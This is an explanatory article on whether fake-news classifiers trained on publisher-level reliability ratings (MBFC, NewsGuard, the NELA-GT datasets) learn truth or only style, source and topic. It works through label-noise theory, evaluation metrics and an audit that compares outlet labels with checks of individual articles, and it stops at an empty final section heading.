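# Truthfulness detectors trained on outlet reputation labels: do they learn style or truth?

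## Outlet reputation labels and how they become training data

A misinformation classifier is a program that predicts whether a news article is reliable from its text. Training one requires thousands of articles already labelled as reliable or unreliable, and checking each article takes an expert a good deal of time. Many projects therefore use outlet labels, which are reliability ratings for whole publishers, copied onto every article they publish. In most cases nobody has checked the article itself. It is an open question whether a classifier trained on these labels learns to recognise false reporting or learns how outlets with poor reputations tend to write.

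*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) shows how outlet labels go wrong, using an accurate *Daily Mail* article that was labelled "unreliable". The label came from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), a website that rates news publishers, which had rated the *Mail*'s factual reporting "Low". The article, dated 6 September 2018, reported that Roy Moore, a defeated US Senate candidate from Alabama, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million for tricking him into appearing on a television show. Reuters gave the same sum in *Roy Moore sues Sacha Baron Cohen in $95m defamation case* (Stempel, 2018), and JTA's *Roy Moore sues Sacha Baron Cohen over his humiliating appearance* (2018) confirms that Moore filed the suit in Washington, D.C., that Wednesday. Outlets with high ratings, including the BBC, ran very similar stories the same day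 as the *Mail*.

A fact-checker could have given this story a claim-level label by comparing one statement, such as the $95 million figure, with the court filing, or an article-level label by checking the whole piece and reaching one verdict. The outlet label required no reading of the piece. *Yesterday's News* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2024) describes the same three levels and their drawbacks. Claims give the cleanest labels, but checkers judge them without their context. An article can hold many true statements and one blatant lie, so a single verdict can obscure that mix. A publisher's label adds the assumption that the articles resemble the publisher, and the paper says they need not. Some datasets mix the levels. Their builders verify the false articles one by one, then fill the "true" class with articles from a few mainstream publishers without checking each one.

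### Who rates the outlets, and on what

MBFC is the rater that misinformation researchers lean on most. Media Bias/Fact Check's *About This Data* puts the number of outlets it has reviewed at 10,808. Since January 2025 it has computed a factual-reporting score from four marks, each from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), and Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the weights:

$$\text{score} = 0.40\,F + 0.25\,S + 0.25\,T + 0.10\,B$$

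*F* counts failed fact checks and confirmed cases of misinformation, up to ten. For fact checks, reviewers go back five years and ignore errors that the outlet corrected. *S* is the quality of sourcing, *T* is transparency about ownership, funding, authors and location, and *B* is one-sidedness, including emotional language. Outlets that score 2.0 to 4.4 are labeled "Mostly Factual", 4.5 to 6.4 "Mixed", and 6.5 to 8.4 "Low".

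Under MBFC's weights, an outlet with ten failed fact checks and perfect marks elsewhere scores 4.0 (Mostly Factual), while an outlet with no failed fact checks but the worst possible marks for sourcing, transparency and balance scores 6.0 (Mixed). Real outlets are rarely this extreme. MBFC can lower a rating further for poor transparency, and can list an outlet as "Questionable" mainly because nobody can find out who owns or runs it. Reviewers must read at least ten headlines and five full stories, and may read many more.

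The labels in most existing datasets are older than this formula. *NELA-GT-2018* (Nørregaard, Horne and Adalı, 2019) describes MBFC's earlier method as an average of four scores: biased wording and headlines, factual accuracy and sourcing, choice of stories, and political affiliation. The dataset's factual-reporting label derived from those scores, so it depended partly on wording and politics. A classifier that reacts to loaded headlines is therefore partly reproducing the raters' criteria, which is reasonable for predicting the rating but a problem for predicting truth.

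NewsGuard is a company that employs journalists to rate news sites on a points system. Its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, lists nine criteria. A site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
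| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising clearly | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its content creators | 5 |

NewsGuard describes a site as unreliable if it scores below 60 points. A site that fails only the first two criteria scores exactly 60 and avoids that label. A site that has published nothing false still scores 55, and gets the label, if it issues no corrections, mixes news with opinion, hides its owner, leaves advertising unmarked and omits bylines. NewsGuard used the same weights when Nørregaard and colleagues collected its ratings for 2018.

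None of this is a fault in the ratings, which are meant to tell readers how far to trust a publisher in general. Ownership and corrections are sensible criteria for that purpose. Media Bias/Fact Check asks researchers to use its data "within its intended source-level scope" and notes that Questionable outlets need checking article by article.

Ratings also change. NewsGuard first gave the *Mail*'s website a red rating, its mark for unreliable sites, then changed it to green within months. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, a *Mail* executive had objected that the site published 144,000 articles a year. NewsGuard agreed that volume mattered and that a better measure was how likely a reader was to see false content on a given day. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) has also changed its rating. Its *Daily Mail* entry, updated in October 2026, rates the paper Mostly Factual with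 a score of 4.4, a tenth of a point short of Mixed. A dataset built today could therefore give the same story about Moore's lawsuit the opposite label.

### From a rating to a training set

The best-known datasets of this kind are the NELA-GT series (NELA for "news landscape", GT for "ground truth"). Nørregaard and colleagues built the first between February and November 2018. Twice a day their software read 194 outlets' RSS feeds, which are machine-readable lists of new articles, and saved each article's title, text, date and source. They left out small local outlets and those without a working feed. They then gathered ratings from eight sites, including NewsGuard and MBFC, and found at least one rating for 154 outlets.

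Three later releases drew their labels from fewer raters. *NELA-GT-2019* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2020) dropped NewsGuard because it had moved behind a paywall. *NELA-GT-2020* (Gruppi, Horne and Adalı, 2021) and *NELA-GT-2022* (Gruppi, Horne and Adali, 2022) kept only MBFC's ratings because they were the most complete set openly available. The team advised other researchers to compare MBFC with further sources where they could.

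| Release | Articles | Outlets | Ratings from |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELA-GT-2018 | 713,534 | 194 | eight sites |
| NELA-GT-2019 | 1.12 million | 260 | seven sites, without NewsGuard |
| NELA-GT-2020 | 1,779,127 | 519 | MBFC |
| NELA-GT-2022 | 1,778,361 | 361 | MBFC |

Most classifiers need a simple category to predict, so researchers have to group outlet ratings into a few labels. The 2019 release marks an outlet unreliable if MBFC lists it as conspiracy or pseudoscience or rates its factual reporting low or very low. Outlets rated mixed stay mixed, and those rated high or very high become reliable. Verhoeven and colleagues instead label Questionable, conspiracy-pseudoscience and satire outlets unreliable and all others reliable. Under that rule the *Mail*, which MBFC now files under "Right Bias", would count as reliable. The *Iffy Quotient Whitepaper* from the University of Michigan's Center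 for Social Media Responsibility sorts sites into "Iffy" and "OK" by NewsGuard's rating, with MBFC's as the fallback, and acknowledges "imprecise criteria and fallible human judgments".

The next step is to give each article its outlet's rating, a process that produces errors at scale. When Verhoeven and colleagues rebuilt the labels for the six yearly collections from 2017 to 2022, they matched each article's web domain to an entry in MBFC's database and found that the original data had wrongly credited many publishers. They also removed duplicates and broken texts, which cut 7.2 million articles to 4.2 million. Their ratings date from October 2024, so an article from 2017 may carry a judgement MBFC made seven years later.

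Training is ordinary text classification. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, gave RoBERTa, a language model already trained on general text, the title and opening of each article, up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model outputs "reliable" or "unreliable", and training adjusts it to match the copied labels as often as possible. It has no court filings, search engine or second report to check the article against. The Moore story is an accurate account of a lawsuit, but training pushes the model to label it "unreliable".

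### Why researchers took this route

Checking articles one by one doesn't produce enough training data. One early collection, from BuzzFeed News, has 1,627 articles checked by five journalists, while many learning algorithms need at least thousands of examples. Checking is also so slow that the news is old by the time the labels exist. An outlet's label can be applied to an article as soon as it appears. Nørregaard and colleagues call this distant supervision, which means training on coarser labels, here those of outlets, as proxies for the article labels one wants.

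Another difficulty is that fact-checkers concentrate on stories that get a lot of attention, which can leave out influential sites. Nørregaard and colleagues give the example of the Drudge Report, an American site of mixed reliability that got only 4% of its visits through social media links and 83% directly. A collection that follows social media would underrate its influence. Verhoeven and colleagues add that fact-checkers prefer claims clear enough to verify, which leaves out opinion and speculation, a sizable part of what appears online.

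Such selection can spoil a dataset whose labels come from real checks. Zhou and colleagues examined FakeNewsNet, which draws on fact-checking sites including GossipCop, a checker of celebrity gossip. A simple model given only the headline words reached about 78% accuracy, while a far larger language model given the full articles reached only 81%. The words the simple model weighted most heavily towards "unreliable" included "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", so it was relying partly on celebrity names, which are no better than outlet names as a test of truth.

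Verhoeven and colleagues make the most careful case for outlet labels. They assume only that an article from a reliable publisher is *more likely* to be factual than one from an unreliable publisher. With enough publishers, years and topics, they argue, the data resembles what a classifier would encounter in use much more closely than a small set of checked stories does. They use the data mainly to measure how much performance drops when the news changes. For that purpose, individual labels can be wrong, as long as the same changes would also hurt a model tested on checked articles. A publisher can be less reliable on average and still be right on a given day, so the Moore story doesn't contradict their argument. But ordinary training treats every copied label as exact, although the label only indicates that an article is more or less likely to be factual.

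Researchers still use labels based on an article's source. *Graph Neural Networks for Misinformation Detection* (2026) compares detectors on seven public datasets and distinguishes datasets annotated by humans from those labelled automatically, by source or by other rules of thumb.

### Scores and shortcuts

Accuracy, one of three scores that recur in this literature, is the share of articles on which the prediction matches the label. If a test set holds 90 reliable and 10 unreliable articles, a program that labels every article reliable has 90% accuracy but detects none of the unreliable ones.

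F1 is calculated for one class at a time. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged articles that carry the label) and recall (the share of articles with the label that the program flagged). A classifier that flags ten articles in the same test set, five of them correctly, has precision and recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.5 for the unreliable class. Its F1 for the reliable class is 0.94, slightly below the 0.95 of the program that never flags anything. An F1 score therefore means little unless the class is stated.

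The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four possible outcomes. With *TP* and *TN* for the correct predictions in the two classes, and *FP* and *FN* for false alarms and misses, Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, define it as

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 on average for coin tossing and −1 when every answer is wrong. The classifier with five correct flags and the program that labels everything reliable both have 90% accuracy, but the classifier gets 0.44 and the program gets 0.

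All of these scores measure agreement with the test set's labels. If those are outlet labels, a classifier scores higher for calling the Moore story unreliable, and an MCC of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the outlet raters.

High agreement can also come from a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct, and so can fail on new data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that identifies cows well on grass but poorly elsewhere. In an example closer to news, a model for detecting pneumonia in X-ray scans did well on scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token in the scan, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

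A news classifier can rely on the outlet as that model relied on the hospital, and the shortcut works better here. Every article from a publisher carries the same label, whereas each hospital had patients with and without pneumonia. A model that recognises a publisher from its training data can therefore predict the label every time. Splitting the articles randomly between training and test sets does not expose this, because the same outlets appear in both. When Zhou and colleagues kept the test outlets out of training, the accuracy of their RoBERTa model with full articles fell from 97% to 80%.

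## Why a model can fit outlet labels without learning what is true

Basic probability shows how much agreement with outlet labels can differ from agreement with the facts. *X* is an article's text, *S* is the outlet that published it, and *R* is the outlet's label, where *R* = 1 means "unreliable". *V* is the article's veracity, where *V* = 1 means false, so that 1 is the unfavorable value for both *R* and *V*. Every article from the same outlet has the same *R*, but *V* can vary from one article to the next.

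### What training estimates

Most of these classifiers output a probability, *u*, that an article carries the label "unreliable". Training lowers a penalty called log loss, which is −log *u* if the label is "unreliable" and −log(1 − *u*) if it is "reliable". Suppose that among articles with text like *x*, a share *q* carry the label "unreliable". The average penalty on them is

$$L(u) = -q\log u - (1-q)\log(1-u)$$

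and its only minimum is at *u* = *q*. If 80% of such articles come from unreliable outlets, any answer other than 0.8 costs more on average. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) calls a penalty with this property strictly proper. With enough data and a flexible enough model, then, training on outlet labels produces an estimate of *P*(*R* = 1 | *X* = *x*), and veracity does not enter the calculation anywhere. Someone who wants to know whether the article is false needs *P*(*V* = 1 | *X* = *x*).

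Write *q*(*x*) for the probability of an "unreliable" label and *p*(*x*) for the probability that the article is false. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give the general relation between them:

$$q(x) = \big(1-b(x)\big)\,p(x) + a(x)\,\big(1-p(x)\big)$$

Here *a*(*x*) is the share of true articles with text *x* that carry the label "unreliable", and *b*(*x*) is the share of false ones that carry the label "reliable". The formula follows from counting alone, because articles labelled "unreliable" are either false with the right label or true with the wrong one.

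### When wrong labels do no harm

Wrong labels are not fatal in themselves. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, study class-conditional noise, in which *a* and *b* are the same for every text. Imagine a clerk who copies out correct verdicts and makes random slips, perhaps more often on one verdict than on the other. Given the true verdict, the wording of the article is no help in guessing where the slips are. The relation then becomes a straight line:

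$$q(x) = a + (1-a-b)\,p(x)$$

As long as *a* + *b* is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so sorting articles by *q* puts them in the same order as sorting by *p*. Only the cut-off changes: an article is more likely false than true when *q*(*x*) exceeds (1 + *a* − *b*)/2, rather than one half. On an artificial dataset, Natarajan and colleagues still got over 88% accuracy with 40% of the training labels wrong. Physicists have used the same result to separate gamma rays from other particles. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) notes that the only remaining difficulty is finding the cut-off.

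In the simplest kind of label noise, every label has the same chance of being wrong. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that this noise doesn't change how candidate classifiers rank in expectation, so with enough data, the one that best fits the noisy labels also best fits the true labels.

Menon and colleagues prove that label noise can depend on the text without changing the most accurate classifier, as long as the chance of a wrong label for any given text is below one half and is the same whether the article is true or false. Annotators who make more mistakes on difficult articles might produce such noise.

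### Why outlet labels break the condition

Errors in outlet labels correlate with how articles are written, even among articles that are all true. Each article gets its outlet's label, and its writing helps identify the outlet. If the errors were class-conditional noise, every true article would have the same chance of being labeled "unreliable", however it was written.

The ISOT corpus, a widely used collection whose "real" articles all come from one news agency, is an extreme case. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name, Reuters, in 99.2% of the "real" articles and 0.04% of the "fake" ones. Guessing "fake" for an article without the name would therefore almost always match the corpus's label, even if the article were true. Verma separates the content that bears on truth from a "provenance signature", the publisher's habits of style, format and editing.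 Training doesn't reward a model for using the content instead of the signature, so the model will use the signature if it is easier to pick up. A bigger model or more articles from the same publishers won't fix this.

If the text fully identifies an unreliable outlet, then *a*(*x*) = 1, because every true article there has the wrong label, and *b*(*x*) = 0, because every false article has the right one. The general relation then gives *q*(*x*) = 1 whatever *p*(*x*) is, so the score contains no information about whether the article is false. Menon and colleagues have to rule this case out by assumption, because *a* + *b* = 1 leaves nothing to learn from.

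One can test whether the noise is class-conditional without fact-checking any articles. If it is, the text can help predict the outlet label only by indicating whether the article is true. In that case, on a test set with equal numbers of each label, a text classifier that beats guessing can't match the outlet labels more often than correct true/false labels would. Zhou and colleagues used balanced labels and reached 97% accuracy on a random split. With class-conditional noise, that would require at least 94% of the articles from unreliable outlets to be false. Their 80% accuracy on unseen outlets would require at least 60%. Media Bias/Fact Check advises checking Questionable outlets article by article, which hardly fits with 94%.

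A better training method cannot, in general, recover the truth from the same labels. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, show that when the noise may depend on both text and veracity, the worst-case excess error stays proportional to the average noise rate. Ordinary training achieves the best possible guarantee, and improving on it requires some correctly labelled articles or strong assumptions about the data. Because this is a worst-case result, the error could be lower on a particular news collection.

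Giving a model more information can also make it worse at predicting the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, study models that use arrests as a proxy for crime. In their simulation, adding a person's neighbourhood always improved the prediction of future arrests, but it worsened the prediction of future offending when neighbourhood had little effect on behaviour. Of two people with equal arrest records, the one in the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, yet is more likely to be arrested again. When the prediction is linear in the added feature, they recommend leaving that feature out if, given the other features, its correlations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs.

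Suppose unreliable news outlets run a lot of accurate celebrity coverage. Articles that name celebrities would then be more likely to be labeled "unreliable" but less likely to be false. A model that used those names would predict the labels better while wrongly rating accurate articles as less likely to be true.

### The best case for outlet labels

In symbols, Verhoeven and colleagues' assumption is that the share of false articles at unreliable outlets, *c*₁, is larger than the share at reliable ones, *c*₀. That is weaker than class-conditional noise and much easier to believe, but it compares only averages. To make a strong case for outlet labels it needs a companion: that the text contains no information about truth beyond the outlet's class. Then

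$$p(x) = c_0 + (c_1 - c_0)\,q(x)$$

If an article's text gives no evidence about whether it is true beyond indicating what kind of outlet printed it, the probability that the article is true rises in a straight line with its outlet score. The score then ranks articles by truthfulness as well as any text model can. Even a model trained on a million individually checked articles would put them in the same order.

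Medical statisticians use a similar condition to decide when a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, can stand in for a slow outcome, such as strokes. The condition, set out in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020), is that the treatment should have no further connection with the outcome once the quick measurement is known. For news, the text corresponds to the treatment, the outlet label to the quick measurement, and whether the story is true to the outcome.

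Under this assumption, once we know the outlet's class, we can't use the text to tell a true article from a false one.

| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outlets | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Reliable outlets | 25 | 475 | 500 |
| Total | 175 | 825 | 1,000 |

A perfect outlet classifier flags the 500 articles in the top row and scores 100% on *R*. On *V* it correctly classifies 150 false articles and 475 true ones, for an accuracy of 62.5%. A program that labels every article true scores 82.5%. In general, flagging everything from unreliable outlets is more accurate than labeling every article true only if more than half of what those outlets publish is false.

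Accuracy is too harsh a measure here, though, because the outlet score is a decent way to decide which articles to check first, even if it is a bad way to decide which are false. Among the flagged articles, 30% are false (the precision), and they include 86% of all the false articles (the recall). The classifier's MCC on veracity is 0.33. An editor with time to check 500 articles would find 150 false ones by starting with the flagged half, compared with about 88 by picking at random.

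A second, imaginary model flags only the 150 false articles from unreliable outlets. It is right about veracity 97.5% of the time, missing only the 25 false articles from reliable outlets. Against the outlet labels it scores 65%, because it clears 350 true articles whose outlets are labelled unreliable. Training on outlet labels would move this model towards the first model, which is right about veracity 62.5% of the time.

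### Identity, shared style and topic

"The model learned the source" can mean several things, and they behave differently outside the training data.

A model may learn to recognise particular outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues found that articles from one publisher tend to share bylines, attribution messages or requests for donations, even after cleaning. A model that had memorised these features, as Zhou and colleagues' models could, would have no basis for labelling articles from a new outlet.

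A model trained on outlet labels may learn a style that many unreliable outlets share, such as loaded headlines or few named sources. This style would carry over to a new outlet that writes the same way, but the model would fail on a sober-looking site that makes things up and on a truthful tabloid.

A model may instead learn topic. In the ISOT corpus, the "real" articles carry two subject tags and the "fake" ones carry six others, so Verma could separate the classes perfectly from the tag alone. Topic can also help a model classify a new outlet if that outlet covers the same topics as others in its class. Rewriting an article in another style should not change the score of a model that relies on topic.

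| What the model has learned | Article from an unseen outlet | Same facts in a new style | One altered fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of outlets | Close to guessing | Score changes if the outlet's marks disappear | No change |
| Style shared by a class | Right if the outlet writes like its class | Score follows the style | No change |
| Topic | Right if the outlet covers what its class covers | No change | No change, unless the topic shifts |
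| Truth | As good as on familiar outlets | No change | Score moves towards "false" |

Real models probably mix all of these. An experiment by Verhoeven and colleagues helps separate publisher identity from the rest. They masked each publisher's references to itself, then trained the same kind of model to predict the publisher instead of its reliability class. It scored an MCC of 0.18, against 0.46 for reliability, and did reasonably well only on the most prolific publishers. They conclude that recognising publishers cannot entirely explain the reliability scores. That seems right, but the low score understates how much recognising publishers could help. Choosing among hundreds of publishers is much harder than choosing between two classes, and a model that confuses one unreliable outlet with another still gets the reliability label right.

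Testing a model on outlets it hasn't seen in training rules out the explanation that it recognizes individual outlets, but it may still rely on style and topics that outlets share. This precaution matters even when people have labeled each article separately. Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, used 34,737 articles annotated individually for political ideology, and still kept the test outlets out of training so that the model could not detect the source instead of the ideology. They also found that background information about the source improved predictions considerably, so the source does provide evidence about an article, at least about its ideology.

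### Why text alone often cannot settle truth

The last column of the table is the only one in which truth differs from all three alternatives, and it is a hard test for a model that reads only the article. If the $95 million in the Roy Moore story were changed to $59 million, both versions would be fluent, plausible and about the same lawsuit. The court filing shows which figure is right, but it is not part of the article's text.

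The *p*(*x*) defined above is often well away from both 0 and 1. Even with perfect training labels, a text-only classifier's accuracy cannot exceed the average, across articles, of the larger of *p*(*x*) and 1 − *p*(*x*). Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, came close to this situation by adding or removing two negations in newspaper articles. A detector trained on examples of these edits was right 53% of the time. Machine-generated falsehoods also fooled people, but people did better when they had access to outside sources.

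An article's text can give some evidence about whether it is true. It can contradict itself or get a well-known date wrong, and a large language model has a lot of stored knowledge to check it against. Verhoeven and colleagues gave a sample of 28,000 articles to DeepSeek Reasoner, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. It reached an MCC of 0.52 on the outlet labels, compared with 0.41 for their own trained classifier. However, its reasoning often referred to quoted publishers and other names whose reliability was part of its stored knowledge, so some of the advantage may have come from having more information about sources. Stored knowledge also can't confirm a report of a lawsuit filed after training ended. A system can check that report by looking up the filing, but it is then using more than the article's text.

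### Ranking articles from the same outlet

The most direct test is to fact-check individual articles from a single outlet and see whether the model gives the false ones higher "unreliable" scores than the true ones. The usual measure is AUC (area under the curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen false article scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, with ties counting half. A model that uses only the outlet's identity gives all of these articles the same score, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

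An AUC for the whole collection can hide this. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a study of machine learning in medicine, splits the overall figure into comparisons within groups and comparisons across them. Applied to the perfect outlet classifier and the 1,000 invented articles, the split looks like this:

| False article from | True article from | Share of all pairs | Ranked correctly |
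|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outlet | Reliable outlet | 49% | 100% |
| Unreliable outlet | Unreliable outlet | 36% | 50% |
| Reliable outlet | Reliable outlet | 8% | 50% |
| Reliable outlet | Unreliable outlet | 6% | 0% |

The classifier cannot tell true from false within either class, yet its overall AUC is a respectable-looking 0.72. The problem is worse with single outlets instead of classes. If a hundred outlets had similar sizes and records, only about one true-false pair in a hundred would come from the same outlet, so a complete failure on those pairs would barely change the overall AUC.

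The bottom row should be measured separately because it compares true stories from unreliable outlets, such as the *Mail*'s on Moore, with false stories from better-regarded outlets. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) proposes similar scores for texts about different identity groups, including one that compares negative examples in a group with positive examples outside it. If the group is an outlet and the positive examples are false articles, a low score means that the model often rates the outlet's true articles as more likely to be false than other outlets' false articles.

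Outlet labels don't train a model to distinguish an outlet's true articles from its false ones, because all of them have the same label. The model could still pass the same-outlet test if the outlet's inventions read like the output of unreliable outlets in general and its accurate reports read like news agency copy. A model of shared style would then rank the articles correctly. Outlet labels would be useful in that case, but the model would fail once someone wrote the inventions in agency style. Topic can produce the same effect, for instance if an outlet is accurate on sport and careless on medicine, so the true and false articles in the test should also match in subject.

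The practical obstacle is the number of checked articles. If *m* false and *n* true articles come from one outlet and the model is only guessing, its AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}}$$

If 5 of 100 articles are false, a detector that guesses can score anywhere from roughly 0.24 to 0.76. If 30 are false, the range narrows to about 0.38 to 0.62. A convincing test therefore has to combine results from many outlets, and someone has to check each article, which is the work that outlet labels were meant to avoid.

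## Audits that compare outlet labels with checks of individual articles

*Misinformation Detection Algorithms and Fairness across Political Ideologies* (Park, Mergerson and colleagues, 2023) compares outlet labels with checks of several hundred individual political articles. The Rutgers University team started with 102,000 articles from NELA-GT-2018 whose outlets had both a credibility rating from NewsGuard and a left or right label from BuzzFeed. They kept stories about US politics from the first ten days of February 2018 and dropped satire and outlets with a foreign focus. They then drew 250 articles from each of four groups: left-leaning outlets rated "real", left-leaning outlets rated "fake", right-leaning outlets rated "real", and right-leaning outlets rated "fake".

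A journalism professor and two doctoral students, one of them a former professional fact-checker, refined the coding rules over four rounds of practice. The students then split the 1,000 articles between them and checked each article's claims against fact-checking sites, primary documents such as bills and recordings of speeches, or coverage in several reputable newspapers. An article was "mostly true" if every significant number, quotation and event was accurate and its opinions were clearly opinions. It was "a mix of true and false" if it had a misleading headline or even one major claim that was exaggerated, speculative or out of context. It was "mostly false" if its central claim was false, or if many claims were inaccurate or lacked essential context.

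Krippendorff's alpha for the coders' verdicts on 110 test articles was 0.73 for credibility and 0.91 for political leaning. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Of the 1,000 articles, 93 were not about US politics, 104 were politically neutral and 97 contained nothing the coders could verify, often because they were pure opinion. That left 706, of which 516 were mostly true, 169 mixed and 21 mostly false. The paper merges the last two groups and calls all 190 articles "fake news".

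### How often the labels matched

The main comparison leaves out 44 articles from CNN and NPR, which had a centrist label and so belonged to neither political side.

| | Article coded fake | Article coded real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet rated fake | 118 | 250 | 368 |
| Outlet rated real | 72 | 222 | 294 |
| Total | 190 | 472 | 662 |

The two labels agree on 118 + 222 = 340 articles, or 51%. By the coders' standard, 32% of the articles at outlets rated fake were fake, compared with 24% at outlets rated real. In Rutgers University's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, co-author Lauren Feldman says that labelling articles by source is as bad an idea as flipping a coin.

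Raw agreement depends on how common each label is, so Cohen's kappa gives a fairer test of that comparison. It subtracts the agreement that two unrelated sets of labels would reach with the same totals:

$$p_e = \frac{368}{662}\cdot\frac{190}{662} + \frac{294}{662}\cdot\frac{472}{662} = 0.476, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.514 - 0.476}{1 - 0.476} \approx 0.07$$

A coin flip would score 0, so Feldman's comparison is close. But outlet labels could have matched the coders on at most 73% of the articles in this sample, because more than half came from outlets rated fake, while the coders judged only 29% fake. Reaching 73% would have required all 190 fake articles to come from outlets rated fake. Calling every article true would have matched the coders on 71%.

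Political leaning gave a very different result. Outlet and article labels agreed on 631 of the 662 articles (95%, kappa about 0.91), partly because the neutral articles had been removed. Ganguly and colleagues (2020), whom Park and colleagues cite, found that more than half of 460 articles on guns and immigration did not match their outlet's leaning, but they used crowd workers and kept a neutral category. Still, a partisan site takes its side in almost every political story, which is more often than it gets stories wrong.

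### Differences between outlets

Bipartisan Report, a left-leaning site, had a fake rating, yet only 12 of its 76 articles were fake. News Busters, on the right, had a real rating, and 32 of its 79 articles were fake. These are the outlets with at least 30 articles in the sample:

| Outlet | Outlet label | Articles | Coded fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer Report | fake | 63 | 75% |
| Infowars | fake | 43 | 30% |
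| Breitbart | fake | 80 | 23% |
| Bipartisan Report | fake | 76 | 16% |
| Shareblue | fake | 62 | 11% |
| News Busters | real | 79 | 41% |
| CNS News | real | 31 | 32% |
| National Review | real | 37 | 24% |
| Politicus USA | real | 47 | 17% |
| Salon | real | 76 | 5% |
| CNN | real | 39 | 0% |

The case for outlet labels depends on unreliable outlets publishing a higher share of false articles than reliable ones. In the full sample they do, at 32% versus 24%, but removing a single site can reverse the result. Without Palmer Report, the share for outlets rated fake drops to 23%, slightly below the share for outlets rated real. Without News Busters, the share for outlets rated real drops to 19%, and the gap widens from 8 to 13 percentage points.

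The labels also worked much better for left-leaning outlets than for right-leaning ones. On the left, 32% of articles from outlets rated fake were fake, against 12% from outlets rated real. On the right, the figures were 32% and 36%, though without News Busters both are 32%. Park and colleagues conclude that the mismatch was worse on the left, because the total number of fake articles there fell furthest short of what the outlet labels implied. (Their table for this seems to swap the real and fake counts for right-leaning articles.) But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in totals. Compared article by article, outlet labels matched the coders' ratings 55% of the time on the left and 48% on the right.

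### Weak points in the study

The measured agreement depends heavily on whether mixed articles count as fake. An article with one exaggerated claim is very different from an invented story, and only 21 articles were mostly false. However, counting only those 21 as fake makes the outlet labels look worse. Even if all 21 came from outlets rated fake, they would be only 6% of those outlets' articles, and overall agreement could not exceed 48%.

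Even if all 97 articles discarded as unverifiable came from outlets rated fake and were counted as fake, the share of fake articles at those outlets would be 46%, so most of their articles would still carry the wrong label.

The article verdicts contain errors too, since a single student coded each article in the final round. Professional fact-checkers also often disagree with one another. In *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), professionals checked 135 popular articles from low-quality outlets within 72 hours of publication, and one checker matched the others' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for several raters) of only 0.42 among its professional fact-checkers.

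Random coding errors weaken the measured correlation between outlet and article labels, but not by enough to explain why it is only 0.08. A standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the coders' reliability, which raises it to about 0.10 if reliability is 0.73 and 0.13 if it is 0.42. Errors that favour particular outlets are harder to correct. The paper mentions hiding the source from coders only for the political coding. If the student coders could see the outlet's name while they judged credibility, its reputation would probably have biased their verdicts towards the outlet label and inflated the correlation.

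The choice of outlets is a more serious limit. Every article in the cross-table comes from one of 16 outlets with a left or right label, so the outlets rated real are mostly partisan sites such as News Busters, Salon and Politicus USA. None of the 44 articles from CNN and NPR was fake, and adding them back raises agreement to 54% and lowers the fake share at outlets rated real to 21%. More articles from mainstream newsrooms would have widened the gap further. Ten days of American political news are also weak evidence about health or science reporting.

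Park and colleagues then trained a classifier on the article verdicts, using measures of structure, sentiment, subjectivity and political vocabulary. It was right 74.5% of the time. Always answering "true" would score 73.1%, because by their own counts 516 of the 706 articles were true, so the classifier learned very little about separating true articles from fake ones. Park and colleagues instead give 58.9% as the score for always choosing the more common class, and call their classifier noticeably better. Its accuracy was 81.5% on left-leaning articles and 65.9% on right-leaning ones, which they report as a political bias. Always answering "true" would score about 80% and 64%, so most of that gap reflects the larger share of fake articles on the right.

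They had earlier used the same features and method to train and test a classifier on outlet labels, and it reached 87.9%. They suggest that identifying an outlet from its language is easier than separating true from fake articles at the same outlet. That is plausible, but part of the drop may come from the article-level classifier's small training set of about 565 examples.

### Studies in which outlet labels did better

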